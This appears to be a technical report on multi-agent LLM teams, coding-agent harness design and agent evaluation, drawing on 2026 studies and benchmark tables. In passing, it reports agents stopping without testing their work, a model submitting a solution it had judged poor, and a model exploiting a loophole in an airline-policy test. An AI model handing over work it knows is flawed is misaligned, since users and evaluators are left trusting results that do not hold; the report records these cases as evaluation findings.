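The financial questions divided naturally among agents. One could read the news and regulations, another the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. The Minecraft tasks had no such natural division. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could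 already see the inventory.

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and team designs. This contradicts Osmani's claim that three focused agents consistently outperform one generalist working three times as long.

However, the budget was small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns and a team with a coordinator took 27.7, so the team had about 170 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for the single agent. This problem is milder with a larger budget. Anthropic measured what a team can do with more tokens, while Kim and colleagues kept the budget fixed and measured the team's losses.

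The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, but that figure estimates extra work from token records. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The independent design was also unusually weak because it lacked even a simple vote, which would have caught some mistakes.

The paper also proposes that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. This matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on the software and command-line problems, though these had only 20 tasks each. It fits the office tasks poorly, because the single agent scored 62.9% there and decentralized teams still did better, at 66.4%. The statistical relationship behind the threshold also weakened when the researchers corrected for testing many relationships at once. The threshold shouldn't be treated as a fixed rule, but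 it does give builders good reason to measure the single agent first.

### How teams go wrong

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, classifies failures in teams of agents. It organizes 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarizes it. They fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares from an analysis of just over 200 runs:

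- Poor specification of the task or the system accounted for 41.77% of failures. An agent might disobey the task description or repeat a step.
- Misalignment between agents accounted for 36.94%, for example when one ignored what another had told it.
- Inadequate checking accounted for 21.30%.

A single agent can also repeat steps or skip a check, so these shares don't measure how much harm comes from using several agents. The sample may not represent current products either. It included the frameworks AutoGen and CrewAI, and Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied runs on a general-purpose agent framework.

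*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models alone would not remove these failures. This is plausible for lost information, because even an excellent model can't work around a broken oven that nobody mentioned. But better models also reduce the need for a team. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of using several agents shrank as the underlying model improved.

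Agents can introduce errors when they check each other's work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that forecast probabilities. In one case, criticism from the other agents made a correct minority give up its view. In another, agents working in sequence produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. These individual cases don't show how often such errors happen.

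Agents with different owners have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists some that have no equivalent in MAST, such as failing to discover that another agent has a needed ability. Others, such as not asking for clarification, become more serious. If the user's meal assistant doesn't ask whether the shop's agent can deliver after six, the two agents have no shared history where it could find the answer.

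### Larger teams and newer models

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on web research. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, but this is an extrapolation from older models with small budgets.

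Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from companies' own products. In March, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a coordinator that assigns parts of a job to other Devin agents, each with its own virtual machine. The coordinator monitors the agents, resolves conflicts and combines their results. Suggested uses include testing every page of a website and checking each package in a codebase for security problems.

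In April, Yan revised his advice in *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. According to ZenML, Cognition now finds that teams of agents work best when one agent writes and the others contribute judgement. The managed Devins partly depart from that rule, since several can change code at once. They avoid most conflicts by working on separate pieces, which requires the coordinator to find pieces that don't depend on each other.

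Cognition's review agent departs from the original advice to share everything. By design, it receives none of the coding agent's history, so it has to work out from the code what the change does. It finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, and about 58% of the bugs are severe. The coding agent then compares the findings with the user's instructions and discards any that don't apply. These figures don't show how many findings were false alarms, or what the reviewer would have found with the full history.

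Cognition also let a small, fast model call a stronger one when it had difficulty with a task. The small model was poor at identifying when to call the stronger model and what to request. Pairing two strong models worked better because each could handle the parts it was best at.

Free communication between agents has been less successful. Cognition gave its agents a tool for messaging one another at will, and the result was chaotic, according to the interview in Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*. A manager with isolated workers remained the practical choice. The interview also compares two demonstrations. The software company Cursor had a swarm of agents build a web browser, while Cognition let a single Devin agent run long enough to recreate a Windows-like operating system. Neither demonstration shows which approach is better, but a very large project doesn't by itself require many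 agents.

### When splitting helps

Splitting a task among agents is most promising when its parts are independent. A useful test is whether two people could do the parts without speaking until the end. Price checks at five shops are independent in this sense, but seven dinners planned from one bag of rice are not unless the main agent first decides how much rice each dinner may use.

A sub-agent is also useful when a job involves far more reading than the main agent needs to remember, as with the recipe search. Compaction can shorten the main agent's history afterwards, but a sub-agent keeps the material out of it from the start. Review benefits from a separate agent because that agent hasn't followed the reasoning that led to the mistake. The reviewer still needs the user's requirements, or it may approve a menu that can't be cooked.

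A team's higher success rate has to justify its higher price. Suppose one agent costs $2 per task and a team costs $8, close to the ratio in Anthropic's data. If the team raises success from 35% to 63%, as in the financial tasks, each additional success costs $6 divided by 0.28, or about $21. If it raises success from 62.9% to 66.4%, as debate did in the office tasks, the figure is about $171. Either price could be reasonable for a company analysing an acquisition, but for a meal assistant even $21 would probably exceed the cost of the groceries.

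## How much the harness matters and how to measure it

A builder can spend money on the harness, for example by adding agents, or on a stronger model. People who build agents disagree about which improves performance more.

### The case for each side

Supporters of the harness argue that a model can work only with the information and tools the harness gives it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) goes further and credits the harness, not the model, with determining what an agent can perceive and how it acts. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, objects to engineers who blame the model for every failure and wait for the next version. If an agent breaks a project's convention, for example, the engineer may never have told the agent about it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, work on the harness has been called "harness engineering" since February 2026.

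Public results give the argument some support. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The best and worst harnesses running the same model were 19.4 percentage points apart, and the gap between Claude models in the same harness was 22.8 points, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model.

The opposing argument is that much of a harness makes up for the model's weaknesses, so it should lose value as models improve. On the same leaderboard, the OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than the minimal mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. By September 2026, mini-SWE-agent had solved 97% of the tasks with Claude Opus 5, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Because mini-SWE-agent is only roughly 100 lines of code, it is hard to argue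 that fixing bugs requires a far larger harness, although the test doesn't score safety or ease of use.

### Comparisons with the model held fixed

Leaderboard entries can differ in prompts, versions and budgets, as Guo and colleagues point out, so planned comparisons are better evidence. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain tuned its own coding agent. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly revise another agent's harness. Hu and colleagues ran the same models in mini-SWE-agent and in full products, and Vals AI lists a few models in both kinds of harness.

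| Source | Model | Tasks | Simpler harness | More elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedy | GPT-5.2-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% (default) | 66.5% (tuned) |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.7% (shell only) | 77.0% (revised) |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Max | ProgramBench | 42.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 52.3% (Claude Code) |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 33.7% (mini-SWE-agent) | 34.3% (OpenCode) |
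| Vals AI | Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
| Vals AI | GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.4% (Codex) |

The scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the rows differ in models, dates and limits. Lin and colleagues, for example, extended the time limit to an hour per task. Even one organization's scores may not be comparable over time. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose so much that its graph now leaves out the older results by default.

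Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, so LangChain's gain of 13.7 points means the agent completed about 12 more of them. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread it, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain added instructions to test the work, along with code that intercepted the agent before it finished and reminded it to check the result against the task. The new harness also gave the model a map of its folders and warnings about the time left. After many edits to the same file, it prompted the model to reconsider its approach.

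The reasoning level also had a large effect. With maximum reasoning at every step, the agent kept running out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% one level lower. LangChain tuned the agent on the same tasks it used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

Lin and colleagues automated this kind of tuning. They started with a harness that had only a shell. After each round, an agent studied the records of the runs and edited the harness. After ten rounds, they put each changed part into the original harness by itself.

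| Part added to the original harness | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory (12 lessons from earlier runs) | +5.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 |
| Middleware (code that runs around model and tool calls) | +2.2 |
| System prompt | −2.3 |
| All four | +7.3 |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, well above the gain from the complete harness. Several parts pushed the agent towards the same final check, so together they made it spend turns repeating that check. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% with the complete harness. A change of 2.3 points is about two tasks, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that the new system prompt contributed little by itself, but weak evidence that it did harm.

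The editing agent also had to predict the effects of its changes. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed in the next round, but only 12% of the tasks it expected to break did, and it failed to predict most of the tasks that broke. Anyone who edits a harness should therefore rerun the tasks that already worked.

Supporters of simple harnesses can cite the same experiment. The original shell-only harness scored 69.7%, far above OpenCode's 47.2% and close to Codex's 71.9%.

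Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested the results on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent writes a program from scratch to match the behavior of an existing one. Dedicated file tools raised the scores of two models by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Sub-agents with task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program with the original, added 5.9 and 4.5 points, but sub-agents with generic jobs, such as designing the architecture, lowered both scores.

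Compaction cut the two models' input tokens by 54% and 77% but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details they still needed. Compaction had improved accuracy on Xia and colleagues' search questions, where much of the history consisted of failed searches.

### Simple harnesses and the suppliers' own

SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent as a common baseline so that differences in score reflect the models. Vals AI chose it for the same reason and acknowledges that a better harness may exist for any given model.

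In Vals AI's results, Claude Code and Codex solved fewer problems than mini-SWE-agent but cost much less. With Claude Opus 4.8, an attempt cost $1.92 and took over nine minutes in mini-SWE-agent, compared with $0.67 and just over two minutes in Claude Code. With GPT-5.5, an attempt cost $1.36 in mini-SWE-agent and $0.65 in Codex. The shorter runs suggest that the models did less work per problem in Claude Code and Codex. Different default settings could explain some of the difference, so the results don't isolate the effect of the harness's design.

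METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether model developers' own harnesses let models complete longer tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness, Triframe, in 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only the first comparison sets a developer's product against a simple loop, because Triframe uses sub-agents to give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals.

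*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world work came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. METR's result is evidence against this for tasks that an agent completes alone, but people mostly use these products interactively, and some features may help only when a user is there to steer. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond.

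### Tasks where stronger models gain more

Hu and colleagues also compared mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode across ten models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, OpenCode led by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model but only 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the mid-strength ones most.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, a set of varied tasks that require an agent to use existing code, where only the stronger models benefited consistently from OpenCode. Software repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, which models may also have practised in training, whereas open-ended work gives a capable model more use for extra tools. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

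Evidence from outside coding also contradicts the idea that stronger models always need less help from the harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general-assistant questions that involve searching the web and reading files. Each model worked in a ReAct loop, in a harness that planned before acting, and in one with separate planning, acting and rating roles. Starace had predicted that the stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness.

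Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst harness on the harder questions, at 28 points. That excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; if those count as failures, the gap was 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool, so the tools may account for some of the difference.

### A harness that grew without getting better

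Developers change harnesses often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 18 releases a week for OpenCode and 12 for Codex. To measure the effect of these changes, they tested 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the same model and two runs per task.

The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The system prompt and tool definitions had grown, and the model took 18% more turns, resending the longer prompt each time.

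In one case, token use rose 52% between two releases a day apart, while the success rate stayed at 26%. The later release included rewritten search tools and changes to how the harness presented tool results to the model. Every change passed the project's automatic tests because they checked that the code ran and didn't measure how the agent behaved.

The model was fairly small and had only ten minutes per task, so a stronger model might have made better use of the newer features. Still, a builder who uses someone else's harness should keep it at a fixed version and test each update before adopting it, because users who notice a decline tend to blame the model.

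### Why the model and harness depend on each other

Suppliers' training ties models to the tools of particular harnesses, and the harness also affects what a model can learn. *Co-Harness* (2026) points out that a bad tool definition or a short turn limit can stop an agent from completing the runs that developers would use as training examples. Its method therefore alternates between improving the harness and training the model.

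Tool definitions can greatly affect performance even without such training. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), an untrained agent's success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 3.3% to 16.5% after a mild change to the tools, then fell to 5.2% with a larger one.

A harness tuned for one model can still help others, but by different amounts. Lin and colleagues developed a harness with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning. It raised the model's score by 7.3 points at that setting but by only 2.3 at the settings just above and below, partly because its time and step limits suited the original setting. The same harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 10.1 points. When LangChain tried Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of its own harness, the agent scored 59.6%. LangChain had not tuned that harness for Opus, so the score doesn't show that Opus was worse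 than GPT-5.2-Codex.

An aid for one model can become a burden for the next, as Anthropic's context resets did. Trivedy expects LangChain's warnings about repeated edits to become unnecessary. To-do lists can also have drawbacks. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan in Claude Code, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of going back. When builders change models, they should therefore test the new one with each aid switched off in turn.

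### From the final result to single steps

An evaluation should first measure whether the agent achieved the goal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. The meal assistant's transcript may end with "I've ordered the groceries", but the test should look for the order in the shop's system and check it for nuts.

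A test that requires a particular sequence of steps can penalize a good solution. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer.

Testing single steps is more useful for finding the cause of a failure. Suppose the assistant orders peanut noodles. The builder can check whether the allergy was in the context, whether the search excluded nuts, and whether the recipe listed its ingredients correctly. The builder can then replay the history up to the faulty step and test a fix there, without rerunning the whole task. A fix that passes this test still needs an end-to-end test, because it may cause trouble in later steps.

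Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Each task needs a reference solution to prove it can be solved, and the set should include cases where the agent should not act, such as when a user wants a recipe but no groceries. Tasks the agent completes reliably can become a regression suite, which the builder reruns after every change to catch new failures.

The test itself can be wrong. METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed much better at database queries. The model usually limited the number of results, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness, and much of its lead disappeared once an engineer fixed the fault. Reading some transcripts, including successful ones, helps catch such problems.

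### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. In the Qwen Code experiment, about one task in eight had a different result when the researchers repeated it with the same model and harness.

Over *k* repeated trials, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all do. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* and pass^k is *pᵏ*.

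Suppose two meal assistants both succeed in 75% of trials. Assistant A has a 75% chance of success on every request. Assistant B always succeeds on three quarters of the requests and always fails on the rest.

| | 1 trial | 3 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds at least once | 75% | 98.4% | over 99.9% |
| A succeeds every time | 75% | 42.2% | 5.6% |
| B succeeds at least once | 75% | 75% | 75% |
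| B succeeds every time | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A builder can't tell the two apart from a single trial per request, but they need different remedies. Assistant A would benefit from a reliable check and a retry. Retrying won't help assistant B, so the builder has to find out what its failed requests have in common.

To estimate the measures for one request, the builder can run *n* trials and count the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), and the estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With seven successes in ten trials and *k* = 3, the estimates are 99.2% for pass@k and 29.2% for pass^k. The builder then averages each estimate over all the requests.

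Pass@k suits tasks where someone can discard the failures, such as proposing three menus for the user to choose from. For ordering groceries, pass^k is the better measure, because a user who receives the wrong food one week in four will stop using the assistant.

Running each task more times doesn't make up for having too few tasks. If an agent succeeds at 60% of 50 tasks, the margin of error for its success rate on similar tasks is about 14 points either way. Running two versions of an agent on the same tasks narrows the margin for the difference between them, but a gain of two or three points could still be due to chance.

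### Cost per completed task and the choice of model

The cost per completed task is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Leaving out failures can make an agent look far cheaper than it is. In the Qwen Code experiment, a successful run used about 259,000 tokens on average and a failed one 698,000. At the average success rate of 30.5%, each solved task therefore took about 1.85 million tokens, roughly seven times as many as a successful run. The builder can calculate the time per completed task in the same way.

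It makes sense to start with a strong model. If it fails, the problem is more likely to be in the tools, the instructions or the test. Once it succeeds, the builder has a baseline for testing cheaper models. The table shows some of Vals AI's results with mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | $1.33 | 10 minutes |
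| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 | $0.10 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | $0.04 | 3 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | $0.02 | $0.02 | 64 minutes |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 68.8% | $3.23 | $4.69 | 16 minutes |

The model with the lowest cost per solved task isn't always the best choice, because failures cost money too. Opus 5 costs $1.25 more per attempt than GPT-5.6 Luna, and its failure rate is 4 percentage points lower. It is therefore worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than $1.25 divided by 0.04, or about $31. A failure that wastes an hour of an engineer's time would usually cost more than that, but one that only produces a disappointing recipe would not.

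Vals AI has retired this test because the top scores leave too little room for improvement. A harder task could separate the models much more. Public results are useful for making a shortlist, but the final comparison should use the builder's own tasks, with the harness adjusted somewhat for each serious candidate.

### How deployed agents are built and checked

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models. They typically tried the most powerful models available first, and found them cheap to run compared with the cost of the experts they supported. In the survey, 59% of the agents used more than one model. Some teams sent simple subtasks to smaller models, while others kept an old model running because a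 newer one had broken part of their system.

Most of these agents had little freedom. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a predefined structure, and 68% of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One insurance agent always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need and identified risks, in that order, but the model decided how to complete each stage. Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. For example, an agent that investigated faults in live systems could write reports for engineers but couldn't change anything.

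Human reviewers helped evaluate 74% of the surveyed agents, and a model served as a judge for 52%. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and some questions got few answers, with only 31 on evaluation methods. Models have become capable of much longer tasks since 2025, so teams may now allow more steps. Many teams still find it hard to check their agents' results. A coding team can run its tests within minutes, but the insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.
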